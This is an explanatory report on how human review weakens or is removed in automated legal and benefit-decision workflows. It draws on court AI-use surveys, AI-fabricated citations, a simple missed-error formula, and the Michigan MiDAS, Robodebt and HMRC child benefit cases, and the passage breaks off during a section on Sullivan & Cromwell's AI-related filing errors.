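# Loss of Human Oversight and Quality Drift in Automated Legal Decision Workflows

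## What is an automated legal decision workflow, and where do people check it?

An automated legal decision workflow is a series of steps, some or all carried out by software, that ends in a legal decision, a court filing or a piece of advice. Law firms use these workflows to research and write briefs, courts use them to summarise motions and draft rulings, and public agencies use them to decide who qualifies for a benefit. Some of the software applies fixed rules to form entries. Newer tools use language models, which generate text from patterns in their training text and can produce fluent but false sentences.

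A workflow can have several human checks, which are points where a person could notice an error and correct it before the output takes effect. Sign-off is a person's formal approval of an output, whether or not that person examined it, so a workflow can end in sign-off without any working check before it. A missed error is one that passes every check and reaches the court, the client or the person affected.

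### Current use in courts

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges they counted in the main US federal courts below the Supreme Court. They received 112 replies in December 2025. More than 60% of the judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common task, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions.

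Fewer than a quarter of the sampled judges responded, and those with a strong interest in AI may have been more or less likely to respond than others. The margin of error is about nine percentage points when opinion splits evenly. Jaitley and colleagues also suspect that judges under-report AI use by others in their chambers. Of the respondents, 39.8% said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and several did not know whether their staff used it at all. The survey is therefore more informative about judges' own use of AI than about how the drafts they receive were produced.

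Some courts have moved beyond individual experiments. The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing an AI tool made by Learned Hand in February 2026. According to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, the court's executive officer said that six judges and their research attorneys used it mainly for research, summarising motions and helping to draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often issue before a hearing. A court spokesperson said that the tests involved only motions that judges had already decided, although the contract allows the tool to be used on live cases. In Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026), the head of the court's civil division denied that judges were using generative AI to draft orders. All three statements can be true if the tool helped with drafting only on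 motions that had already been decided. Outsiders cannot confirm this, because the court would not tell CalMatters whether litigants know of any testing on their cases.

Brazilian courts use drafting tools more openly. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes ASSIS, an assistant that the Rio de Janeiro State Court connected to its case management system. A judge can ask it for a draft decision based on the case file and earlier rulings. Judges' workload makes this help attractive. The average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour for each ruling, even without counting hearings or procedural orders.

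### One case from intake to appeal

A hypothetical case can show where people check the work. A warehouse worker loses her job and claims unemployment benefits. The agency denies her claim, she hires a law firm, the firm files a brief, and a judge prepares a ruling. The agency's decision, the firm's brief and the court's ruling all go through roughly the same eight stages.

At intake, the agency receives an online form and a wage record from the employer, the firm interviews its client and scans her papers, and the court accepts the filings. Extraction turns these documents into facts, such as the dates of employment or a chronology of the dispute. Suppose a typist entered the wrong month in the employer's record, so it gives the worker's last day as 12 January, although she started on 2 February. The software copies the date unchanged.

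Finding the law comes next. The firm and the court search for statutes and precedents, while the agency's programmers did most of this work earlier, when they turned the regulations into code. The fourth stage is applying the rule to the facts. If the benefit requires twelve weeks of work, the impossible date produces a negative period of employment and the claim fails. The next stage is drafting a refusal letter, an argument or a ruling, which a senior caseworker, a partner or a judge then signs off. Notice of the result goes out by post to the claimant, by service on the other side, or by an entry on the court's public docket. On appeal, someone outside the original workflow can challenge the result, but often too late to prevent harm, because the refusal has already stopped the payments.

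Each stage can have two kinds of check. A formal check is designed into the procedure and has a person responsible for it. An incidental check is a by-product of other work.

| Stage | Formal check | Incidental check |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | A clerk confirms that the form or filing is complete | The person taking the papers asks why a payslip is missing |
| Extraction of facts | A second person compares the entries with the documents | The clerk who reads the whole file sees that a date is impossible |
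| Finding the law | A citation checker confirms that each authority exists and is still valid | An associate looking for one quotation reads the judgment and finds that it concerned another issue |
| Applying the rule | A supervisor repeats the calculation | A caseworker who knows similar claims finds the refusal odd |
| Drafting | A second reader reviews the text | The writer cannot make the conclusion follow from the facts |
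| Sign-off | The partner, judge or senior official approves the output | The signatory asks the author a casual question that the author cannot answer |
| Notice | A clerk compares the approved version with the one going out | The person addressing the letter spots the wrong employer's name |
| Appeal | A tribunal or higher court reviews the decision | Opposing counsel looks up a case in order to answer it |

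### Why the incidental checks go first

An incidental check lasts only as long as a person does the underlying work. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, feeds court filings into a tool that produces a timeline at once. A law clerk might have spent between half an hour and an hour on the same task. Rodriguez reviews the timeline and prepares for the hearing himself, so a human check remains. But the clerk would also have compared the documents with one another while making the timeline. Someone who reads the finished timeline sees the dates that the software selected and may never open the payslip that contradicts them.

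Someone has to decide to remove a second reader, and others can object. A clerk's chance discoveries were never part of the procedure, so they disappear with the task without anyone deciding to remove them. A manager comparing the cost of the old and new methods would not count them. One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues already saw this problem in delegating to human staff, fearing to "gloss over some nuance that I would have caught" by doing the work personally, and thought AI multiplied the risk.

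Law firms also lose incidental checks when they divide the work. Datoo, a Law Society council member who heads a legal technology firm, describes in the *Law Gazette* how tasks now pass among paralegals, trainees, associates, outside suppliers and AI systems while responsibility stays with the lawyer who signs. His article is an argument without measurements, but it is plausible that each contributor may handle a part competently without anyone reading the whole file.

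Incidental checks can miss errors. A tired clerk may overlook a wrong date, and since nobody records the errors caught this way, the value of these checks is hard to estimate. Software can do better when the mistake is foreseeable. A one-line rule that rejects any last day of work earlier than the first will catch the warehouse worker's problem every time. Mistakes that no programmer anticipated are harder for software to catch, and people reading for some other purpose have been useful for finding them.

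Formal checks can fail too, usually in a more visible way. In July 2025 a federal court in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order that referred to parties, allegations and quotations unconnected to the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*. Judge Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a drafting assistant. His chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but this one went onto the docket without them. A New Jersey judge, Julien Neals, had a similar lapse after an intern used ChatGPT for research, and FedScoop reports that his draft also appeared before the routine reviews. Both judges withdrew their opinions only after litigants pointed out the errors, according to ABA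 Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

Wingate responded by adding formal checks. A second law clerk now reviews every draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case to the final version. The printing rule takes little effort and is rather clever, because someone has to retrieve every case and may also read it.

### Types of error

A check that works well against one type of error can be useless against another. A fabricated citation is a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that a law clerk, after finishing a memo, asked an AI tool out of curiosity to write one on the same question, and that ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Anyone with access to a legal database can detect such an error by searching for the case, but someone has to do the search. Another judge, whose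 caseload has ranged from 3,500 to 5,500, admitted that they were unlikely to find invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless opposing counsel raised them.

A real case that does not support the claim is harder to catch than a fake one, because the case exists and its citation is correct. Only a person who reads the judgment and compares it with the draft will see the mismatch. Research tools connected to a legal database can reduce fake cases, as Jaitley and colleagues observe, but other mistakes, such as a wrong summary of what a court held, are harder to eliminate.

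An omission is something missing from the draft that should have changed the result, such as an exception in the statute or a later case that overruled the one cited. It leaves no suspicious sentence to check, so a reviewer has to know the law or the file independently to notice it. Reviewing only the draft is therefore a weak way to catch omissions.

A wrong fact is a false statement about the people or events in the case, such as the worker's impossible end date. A judge in the survey had heard from a colleague about an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who had never testified. A misapplied rule is a wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts and correct law, as when the agency's program counts twelve calendar weeks where the regulation requires twelve weeks of paid work. This type of error is particularly dangerous in an agency because a mistake in the code recurs in every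 claim with the same features, while a caseworker who misunderstands a regulation makes mistakes in one caseload.

### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula connects the amount of checking with its result:

missed errors = N × e × (1 − r × d)

N is the number of cases, and e is the error rate, the share of cases in which the software's output is wrong. Counting one error per case, the software makes N × e errors. People review a share r of the cases, and the detection rate, d, is the share of errors in those cases that they catch. If they choose the cases at random, they catch a share r × d of all the errors, and the rest get through.

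If a hypothetical tool processes 1,000 cases with an error rate of 5%, it makes 50 errors. If people review every case and detect 80% of the errors they see, they catch 40 and miss 10. If they review a random fifth of the cases, they see about 10 errors and catch about 8, leaving about 42 undetected. Incidental checks also catch errors, although they have no symbol of their own. If a clerk reading the files for another purpose would have caught three of the 10 errors that survive full review, automating the clerk's task raises the number of missed errors from seven to 10, even though the formal procedure is unchanged.

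The meaning of r depends on the form of human supervision. When each output needs a person's approval, r is 100%, at least on paper. Brazil's Supreme Court designed its VICTOR system this way. According to Ferrari and colleagues, VICTOR flags appeals that may raise one of 28 recognised constitutional themes and returns "inconclusive" when the match is uncertain, but a civil servant always makes the final determination.

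If the civil servant saw only the inconclusive appeals, the court would have supervision of exceptions, in which the software handles ordinary cases and people handle those it flags. The reviewed cases are then no longer a random selection, so r must be replaced by the share of all errors that are in the flagged cases. If a flagged fifth of the 1,000 cases holds 60% of the errors, reviewers catch 24 and miss 26, far better than with a random fifth. If it holds only 10%, they miss 46, which is worse than with a random fifth. The second outcome is a real possibility wherever the software flags cases by its own uncertainty, because it may give an impossible date the highest confidence score and not flag the case.

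Review of totals means examining error rates, refusal rates or complaints across many cases. The periodic audits that Brazil's judicial council requires for high-risk court systems can do this. Such a review may reveal a fault that no single file would show, which benefits later claimants but stops none of the 50 errors in the batch under study.

Totals matter most when the error rate changes. If an agency's software is wrong in 5% of cases every month, its managers can measure that rate, budget for it, and decide whether to tolerate or reduce it. Quality drift is a change in the error rate over time that nobody decided to accept. If the error rate e rises from 5% to 8% while people still review every case and catch 80% of the errors, missed errors rise from 10 to 16 per thousand cases. Individual reviewers are unlikely to notice, since each sees only a few more mistakes than before.

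The formula assumes that the detection rate, d, stays the same however heavy the reviewer's workload and however rare the errors. Experiments with human reviewers have tested this assumption. If d were 40%, an office that reviewed all 1,000 outputs would miss 30 errors instead of 10, even though it collected the same number of signatures.

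## What happened when public agencies removed a check?

When an agency drops a human check without replacing it, nobody reviews the cases, and the software's errors reach the people they affect uncorrected. Michigan's unemployment agency, the Australian government and the UK tax authority all did something close to this while looking for people who had been overpaid benefits. All three later had to reopen their decisions, so the public record of what went wrong is unusually detailed.

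These systems compared two sets of official records and applied fixed rules to the differences, and none used a language model. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who notes that the Australian scheme was not technically AI. The error rates of these systems are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of newer tools. The managers' choices about checking are still relevant, because an agency can drop a check whatever software it uses.

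### Michigan's fraud findings

According to Charette, in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to process claims on a 30-year-old mainframe system that required human review of fraud accusations. In October 2013 the agency began issuing fraud findings through a replacement, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which had cost about $44 million. Its aims included eliminating more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff, and ending payments to people who were not entitled to benefits. According to Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the recession had left the agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

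Some of the errors arose because the agency averaged wages. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported theirs by the week, so the agency spread each quarterly total evenly across the weeks. Suppose a man earns $5,200 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging his pay over all 13 weeks makes it appear that he earned $400 in each of the seven weeks for which he truthfully reported no earnings.

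The agency treated such discrepancies as fraud and fined people four times the overpayment. It could then take the money from wages and tax refunds. Charette reports that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold and that the wording of the notices made it easy to admit fraud by accident. The software also searched old claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* describes a six-year look-back that reached claims from 2007, for which few people would have kept weekly pay records.

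The fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million by the state's first review, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and for a while this looked like a success. Lawyers for the unemployed were among the first to see a problem, when appeals surged and they kept winning them. Charette says the agency continued to defend MiDAS despite internal warnings. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a review, and several claimants sued in federal court.

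In August 2015 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting software issue fraud findings. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) explains that trained staff took over every decision and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information. The agency then reviewed its old findings, starting with those the software had made alone. By December 2016 it had reviewed 22,427 of these and overturned 93%, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).

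The agency next reviewed cases that the software had flagged but that had some staff involvement. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The final reversal rates were lower for both kinds of case, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

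| Stage of the review | Software alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| First published figures | 22,427 cases, 93% reversed | 14,454 cases, 47.5% reversed |
| Final figures, August 2017 | 40,195 cases, 85% reversed | 22,589 cases, 44% reversed |
| Difference, by subtraction | 17,768 cases, about 75% reversed | 8,135 cases, about 38% reversed |

The subtraction assumes that the cases reviewed early stayed in the same category, and they may not have. The agency had expected about 28,000 cases with staff involvement and ended with 22,589, while the automated total almost doubled. It did not explain either change in its final announcement. Still, the early and late figures are compatible. The 93% covers a little more than half of the automated findings, so 85% is the better figure for all of them, although Carr and others still give 93% as the system's error rate.

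In most reversals, the agency concluded that the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings that rested on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to obtain, so some reversals mean only that the evidence was too weak. Among the first 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement, only 5% were made because there had been no overpayment. The software was much better at finding overpayments than fraud, but the 400% penalty applied only to fraud.

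The gap between 85% and 44% is not a clean measure of the benefit of having a person involved, because nobody assigned the cases at random. Those sent to an investigator for further work may have been stronger or weaker from the start. Staff also used the same wage-averaging rule as the software, and it accounted for 72% of the early reversals in their cases. All other reasons combined led to reversals in about 13% of the cases reviewed. Without the same breakdown for the automated findings, it is impossible to say how much of the gap would remain if the rule had been sound.

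The averaging figure shows a limit of human checks. An employee who correctly applies a bad rule will approve the bad result, and may be more confident in it after doing the calculation. The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed the averaging, which helped these claimants more than another review of the same files could have.

Correcting the decisions took much longer than making them. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency settled the federal case by promising to keep staff review, send notices by post as well as email, and delay collection while an appeal was pending. The state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, WXYZ reported. *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (State of Michigan, 2019) reports that the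 state had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 residents by February 2019, but about 500 people had still not claimed their money.

Refunds could not undo the bankruptcies and home foreclosures that Carr describes. A separate class action, *Bauserman*, sought damages for these losses. In January 2024, more than eight years after the software stopped issuing findings, a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

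### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Department of Human Services had compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records for years before it automated the work. A large discrepancy could prompt a review. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment, and looked for an explanation for the discrepancy before the department claimed any money back.

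Robodebt began in 2015 as a budget measure. Information Age reports that the government took people out of the process so that it could raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year. No office could have reached that volume by reading files faster, so the government could meet its target only by removing the human check.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest compensation, describes how the scheme worked. The department took a person's income from the tax office, divided it evenly across the period, and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported at the time. Michigan used the same averaging over shorter periods. A casual worker who earned A$19,500 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$750 in every fortnight.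 If she claimed benefits only in the second half, the calculation would wrongly show A$9,750 of undeclared income.

An officer reading her file might have found the date her job ended, but under Robodebt she had to find the evidence herself. The department asked her to explain the discrepancy, and if she did not give enough information, it decided that she owed the debt. This reversed the burden of proof. Because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, this was particularly hard on people who had moved house, lost old payslips or worked for a business that had closed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that income averaging as the scheme used it did not produce accurate results.

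Beach found that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It deducted money from later benefits, seized tax refunds and took funds from bank accounts.

People inside and outside government noticed the problem early. The Department of Social Services repeatedly warned in January and February 2015 that the plan might need new legislation, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The proposal that later went to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use income averaging, and the Royal Commission found the proposal misleading. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Tribunal members also rejected income averaging in many individual appeals.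 The government continued the scheme for almost three more years, despite legal advice that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

Robodebt differs from cases where nobody realised a check was useful. Tribunals identified the error and corrected it for the people who appealed. But each ruling affected only one debt, and officials did not apply the reasoning to the hundreds of thousands of other debts calculated using the same method.

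Compensation has come in stages. The government refunded debts or reduced them to zero, and in 2021 it agreed to a A$112 million settlement. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest for certain claimants, with legal costs included. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, and evidence from the inquiry helped claimants reopen the case and allege misfeasance in public office, a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power.

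On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 claimants have registered for a share, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Those who choose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says payments to those who want an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

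### Child benefit and the missing payroll check

The British case was shorter and smaller, and the evidence about it is better. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but after the first claim HMRC may have no contact with a family until the child is 16. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, describes HMRC's attempt to use airline records to find families who had moved abroad.

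In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC sent the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It warned that the data could not establish where anyone lived, because airline records include people who book a flight and then cancel.

Someone with a continuing job in the UK had probably not emigrated, so experienced HMRC staff first looked each person up in the payroll tax system. The check took some judgement, because an occupational pension can look like a wage and a company director can draw pay from abroad. It removed 12% of the matches. After a few other exclusions, HMRC wrote to the remaining claimants and suspended their payments while it waited for evidence. It eventually found 61% of these 3,656 people ineligible, compared with 50% in its other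 child benefit enquiries.

The pilot had looked even better at first. Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* records a minister's answer that only 933 of the 3,656 had turned out to be eligible, but auditors later counted 1,411. Successful challenges by claimants would produce this kind of increase. Because challenges take time, early results can make such an exercise look more accurate than it is.

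HMRC planned to use experienced tax credit staff for the national rollout in August 2025. They were not available in time, so HMRC brought in temporary workers. Managers judged the payroll check too complicated for these workers and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments were suspended. Staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole project, and nobody formally assessed how the change might affect eligible families.

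Two other changes made matters worse. For trips to most European countries, parents received a 14-page form with more than 70 questions, which HMRC had not tested. The Home Office's search also covered the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and discovered it only after the rollout had started, because the proportion of claimants who matched was about the same as before.

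HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries by October and suspended the payments in every one. It told the auditors that its staff, not software, made each suspension. But those staff no longer had one of the most useful pieces of evidence when they made the suspensions. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin and across the land border had no return flight on record. Marks (2026), a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, reports that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the exercise, or 90%, were eligible.

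Claimants reported the problem by telephone, and weekly calls rose from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September to 13% two weeks later. HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October, when newspapers and members of Parliament had also begun to ask questions, but it still opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, its highest weekly figure. In *Child Benefit*, a minister's written answer, Tomlinson (2026) links the problem to the removal of the payroll check. Complaints are a late signal in any system, and here the overall number of child benefit complaints did not rise.

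By mid-November, HMRC staff had run a simplified payroll check on the open cases and restored 5,327 payments. HMRC also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and let them confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It finished 93% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by the end of December. By April 2026, it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

The auditors compared the outcomes with those of the pilot as a share of all the matches that HMRC investigated. By this measure, the payroll check's share in the pilot is 13% instead of 12%, because the total leaves out claimants whom HMRC had excluded for other reasons.

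| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The National Audit Office warns that the two stages are hard to compare, so the fall from 54% to 38% may not reflect only the loss of the check. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and the auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof. HMRC also said that the simplified payroll check was less strict than the original and favoured the claimant. Some people who would have failed the pilot may therefore have kept their benefit. Conversely, HMRC may have counted some eligible parents as ineligible, because it ended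 payments to people who did not reply.

Dropping the check could not by itself have lowered the ineligible share much on this measure, because the totals include the people HMRC cleared in both stages. It mainly changed when HMRC cleared them. In the pilot those claimants never heard from HMRC, while in the rollout 5,327 families lost their payments before being cleared. If the original check had cleared 13% of matches, as it did in the pilot, about 3,000 of those families would have kept their payments. This estimate is uncertain because of the longer search period, but it measures the harm more directly than the 16-point fall does.

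HMRC relaunched the exercise in March 2026 with the payroll check restored as the first step. Claimants now have a month to respond before HMRC suspends anything, and those who miss that deadline get another month before a final decision. HMRC added ferry and rail records, and it excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland and parents whose child was born after the absence. It introduced the new process in stages, opening at most 50 new enquiries a week at first and 100 from late April, while a separate team checked the handling of every case.

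The caution slowed HMRC down. At 50 enquiries a week, it would have needed about nine years to open as many as it had opened in three months. It later sped up, and Marks reports almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July. HMRC had closed about 650 of them and found nearly half of those claimants ineligible, compared with 39% in the updated figures for the first rollout. This is encouraging, but it covers less than a sixth of the new cases. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% in February because HMRC finished the eligible ones first.

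### When a lead becomes a decision

In all three countries, a match between two databases had been a reason for a person to review someone's case. Once the agencies removed that review, a match alone was enough to impose a penalty, claim a debt or stop a payment. Claimants then had to investigate the matter themselves, with less access to records than the agency had and often with less money than before.

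Most people did not use the remaining check, the right to appeal. Michigan resolved 4,955 of its fraud cases from this period through appeals and reviewed another 62,784 in which the person had not appealed, so about 7% of these cases had gone through an appeal. The state reversed 43,928 of the unappealed cases, according to SBAM, a Michigan business association. An agency that treated the lack of an appeal as agreement would therefore have been wrong in most of them.

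The agencies took very different lengths of time to stop. Michigan issued automated findings for 22 months and Australia used averaging for more than four years, while HMRC halted new enquiries after about three months. HMRC probably stopped sooner partly because it had cut off a regular payment, which parents notice at once, whereas the other two often pursued old claims. HMRC also had little reason to defend the change. Its staff had made a practical decision about temporary workers, and reversing it embarrassed the organisation without undermining the policy, whereas Australian ministers had built the unlawful method into their budget.

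The remedy also depended on what was wrong. HMRC could restore a payroll check that had already worked in its pilot. In Michigan and Australia, adding a final human reviewer would have helped only if the reviewer could reject the averaging rule, which Michigan's own staff had applied.

The savings were real in some cases. The review upheld nearly 19,000 of Michigan's fraud findings. HMRC used travel data to find thousands of people its earlier methods had missed, and it estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, although it had assumed £128 million for the year. Marks now expects the five-year total to fall short of the original £350 million. Robodebt is the clear exception, since the government spent far more on the scheme than the A$751 million it recovered, which it had no right to keep.

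Judging by HMRC's figures, the payroll check does not appear to have reduced savings. The pilot, which began with the check, prevented about £15 million in wrong payments, or roughly £6,700 for each ineligible claimant. The rollout, which did not begin with it, saved a similar amount per ineligible claimant. Suspending an eligible parent's benefit saves nothing, because HMRC has to repay the money later. Moving the check let the rollout begin without experienced staff, but HMRC then had to train the temporary workers to do it anyway. By February 2026, HMRC had also handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants, almost one for every enquiry it had opened.

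## How does review weaken while a person still signs?

The benefit agencies dropped or moved their checks through decisions that auditors and judges could later identify. In a law firm or a judge's chambers, review can weaken without anyone deciding that checking matters less. The written procedure often stays the same, and a partner or judge still approves every document, but spends less time on each one or assumes that someone else has dealt with the details.

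### More drafts for the same reviewer

Drafting software gives a reviewer more documents to check but no more time to check them. Suppose a supervising lawyer receives 40 drafts in a 480-minute working day. If she does nothing else, she has 12 minutes for each. If a proper check, in which she opens the cited cases and compares the facts with the file, takes 30 minutes, she can check only 16. Checking all 40 would take 1,200 minutes, or two and a half working days.

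She could hold back the other 24 drafts each day, but after a five-day week she would have 120 waiting, which would take 60 hours to review. An office with court deadlines could not keep this up. Her realistic choices are to sign 24 drafts unread each day or to skim all 40.

A reviewer with 12 minutes per draft may catch more errors by skimming all 40 drafts than by checking some of them thoroughly. If a 30-minute check catches 80% of errors and she gives it to a random 40% of the drafts, she catches 32% of all the errors. Skimming every draft is better if she can catch more than 32% of the errors in 12 minutes. She signs all 40 drafts either way, so a manager who counts sign-offs will think the review was complete.

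A reviewer in a hurry also has to decide which parts to read. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that a lawyer who finds the opening paragraphs accurate may relax just before the software invents a case. Their evidence is a calculation with a drastically simplified language model, in which a run of correct legal analysis comes before a fabricated citation. They did not observe any lawyers, so the relaxation is conjecture. Still, picking passages at random instead of starting at the top takes little extra effort.

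### When checking uses up the time saved

Firms buy drafting tools to save time, but checking the drafts uses up some of the time saved. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any efficiency gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. His reasons are that AI is opaque and has no reliable connection to reality, and that lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court.

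Suppose a lawyer needs two hours to research and write a memo that relies on 12 cases, all of which she reads along the way. A tool can produce the memo in 10 minutes, but she will not have read any of the cases. If each case takes eight minutes to read, checking them takes 96 minutes and she saves only 14. If she skips the check, she saves 110. Almost nine-tenths of that saving comes from not checking, so a manager who expects her to save 110 minutes is asking her to skip the check, perhaps without realising it.

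Yuvaraj himself calls his paradox a hypothesis in University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), replying from a practitioner's standpoint, objects that he offers no fresh empirical evidence and that lawyers use these tools for only parts of a file. The objection is fair, because if the memo relied on only three cases, checking would take 24 minutes and the lawyer would save 86. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly distinguishes low-stakes tasks, which take little effort to verify, from core legal work, which takes much more, so the paradox is strongest where a mistake would do the most damage.

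*From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists five options for a lawyer who finds checking too much work: decline the task, do without the tool, use it only for parts she can verify, check everything anyway, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. Relying on the output without any verification or review is not an option. The supervisor with 12 minutes per draft has in effect accepted the remaining risk, but her workload forced her to, and her clients may not know.

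### Work that nobody reads as a whole

A second reader helps only if both keep reading carefully. If each independently catches 80% of errors, together they miss 4%. But each may relax because the other is there. If each then catches only 50%, together they miss 25%, more than the 20% that one careful reader would miss alone.

The same thing can happen between firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases in which courts or opposing lawyers had linked errors in a lawyer's filing to AI. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices, because some had lawyers from more than one, such as when local counsel filed a brief that another firm had drafted. Local counsel may assume that the drafting firm checked the citations, while that firm may expect local counsel to read the brief before filing it.

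Dividing the work by task creates the gap that Datoo described, even when each task is done well. Suppose the warehouse worker's brief relies on a case about seasonal employees. One associate confirms that the case exists and that the brief describes it accurately, another confirms the worker's dates of employment, and the partner improves the argument, but nobody asks whether she was a seasonal employee.

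Review also suffers because it comes last. If a filing is due at five o'clock and the draft arrives at four instead of noon, the reviewer has one hour to check it instead of five, while the people who caused the delay lose nothing. Faster drafting could leave more time for review, but only if the office also sets an earlier deadline for the draft.

Even a successful check can come too early, because the document may change afterward. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude, the AI tool he had used to write it, to correct them, then filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations in it that did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

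Loss of skill weakens review more slowly. Junior lawyers traditionally learned to recognise a doubtful citation by reading many judgments, often while doing tedious work for someone else. If software does that work, the firm saves time now but may later promote reviewers who have never done it. Thomson Reuters' *Teaching verification and judgment* calls a version of this problem the junior lawyer "learning paradox" and recommends a verification checklist that students carry from law school into practice. Thomson Reuters sells legal research software, so it has an interest in a solution that keeps lawyers using such tools. Loss of skill would take years to appear and would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes in training, so it is the most speculative cause discussed here.

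### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Large firms have these problems too. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States, represents the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, part of a Cambodian conglomerate. The bankruptcy case opened in New York on 8 April 2026, and the firm's emergency motion is dated the next day, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*. Nine days later a partner, Andrew Dietderich, wrote to the judge to apologise for fabricated citations and other errors. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found some of them.

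Sullivan & Cromwell already had most of the controls a consultant might recommend. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) quotes Dietderich's account of two training modules that lawyers had to complete before using AI tools. The firm tracked completion and trained lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". It also had a separate process for reviewing citations.

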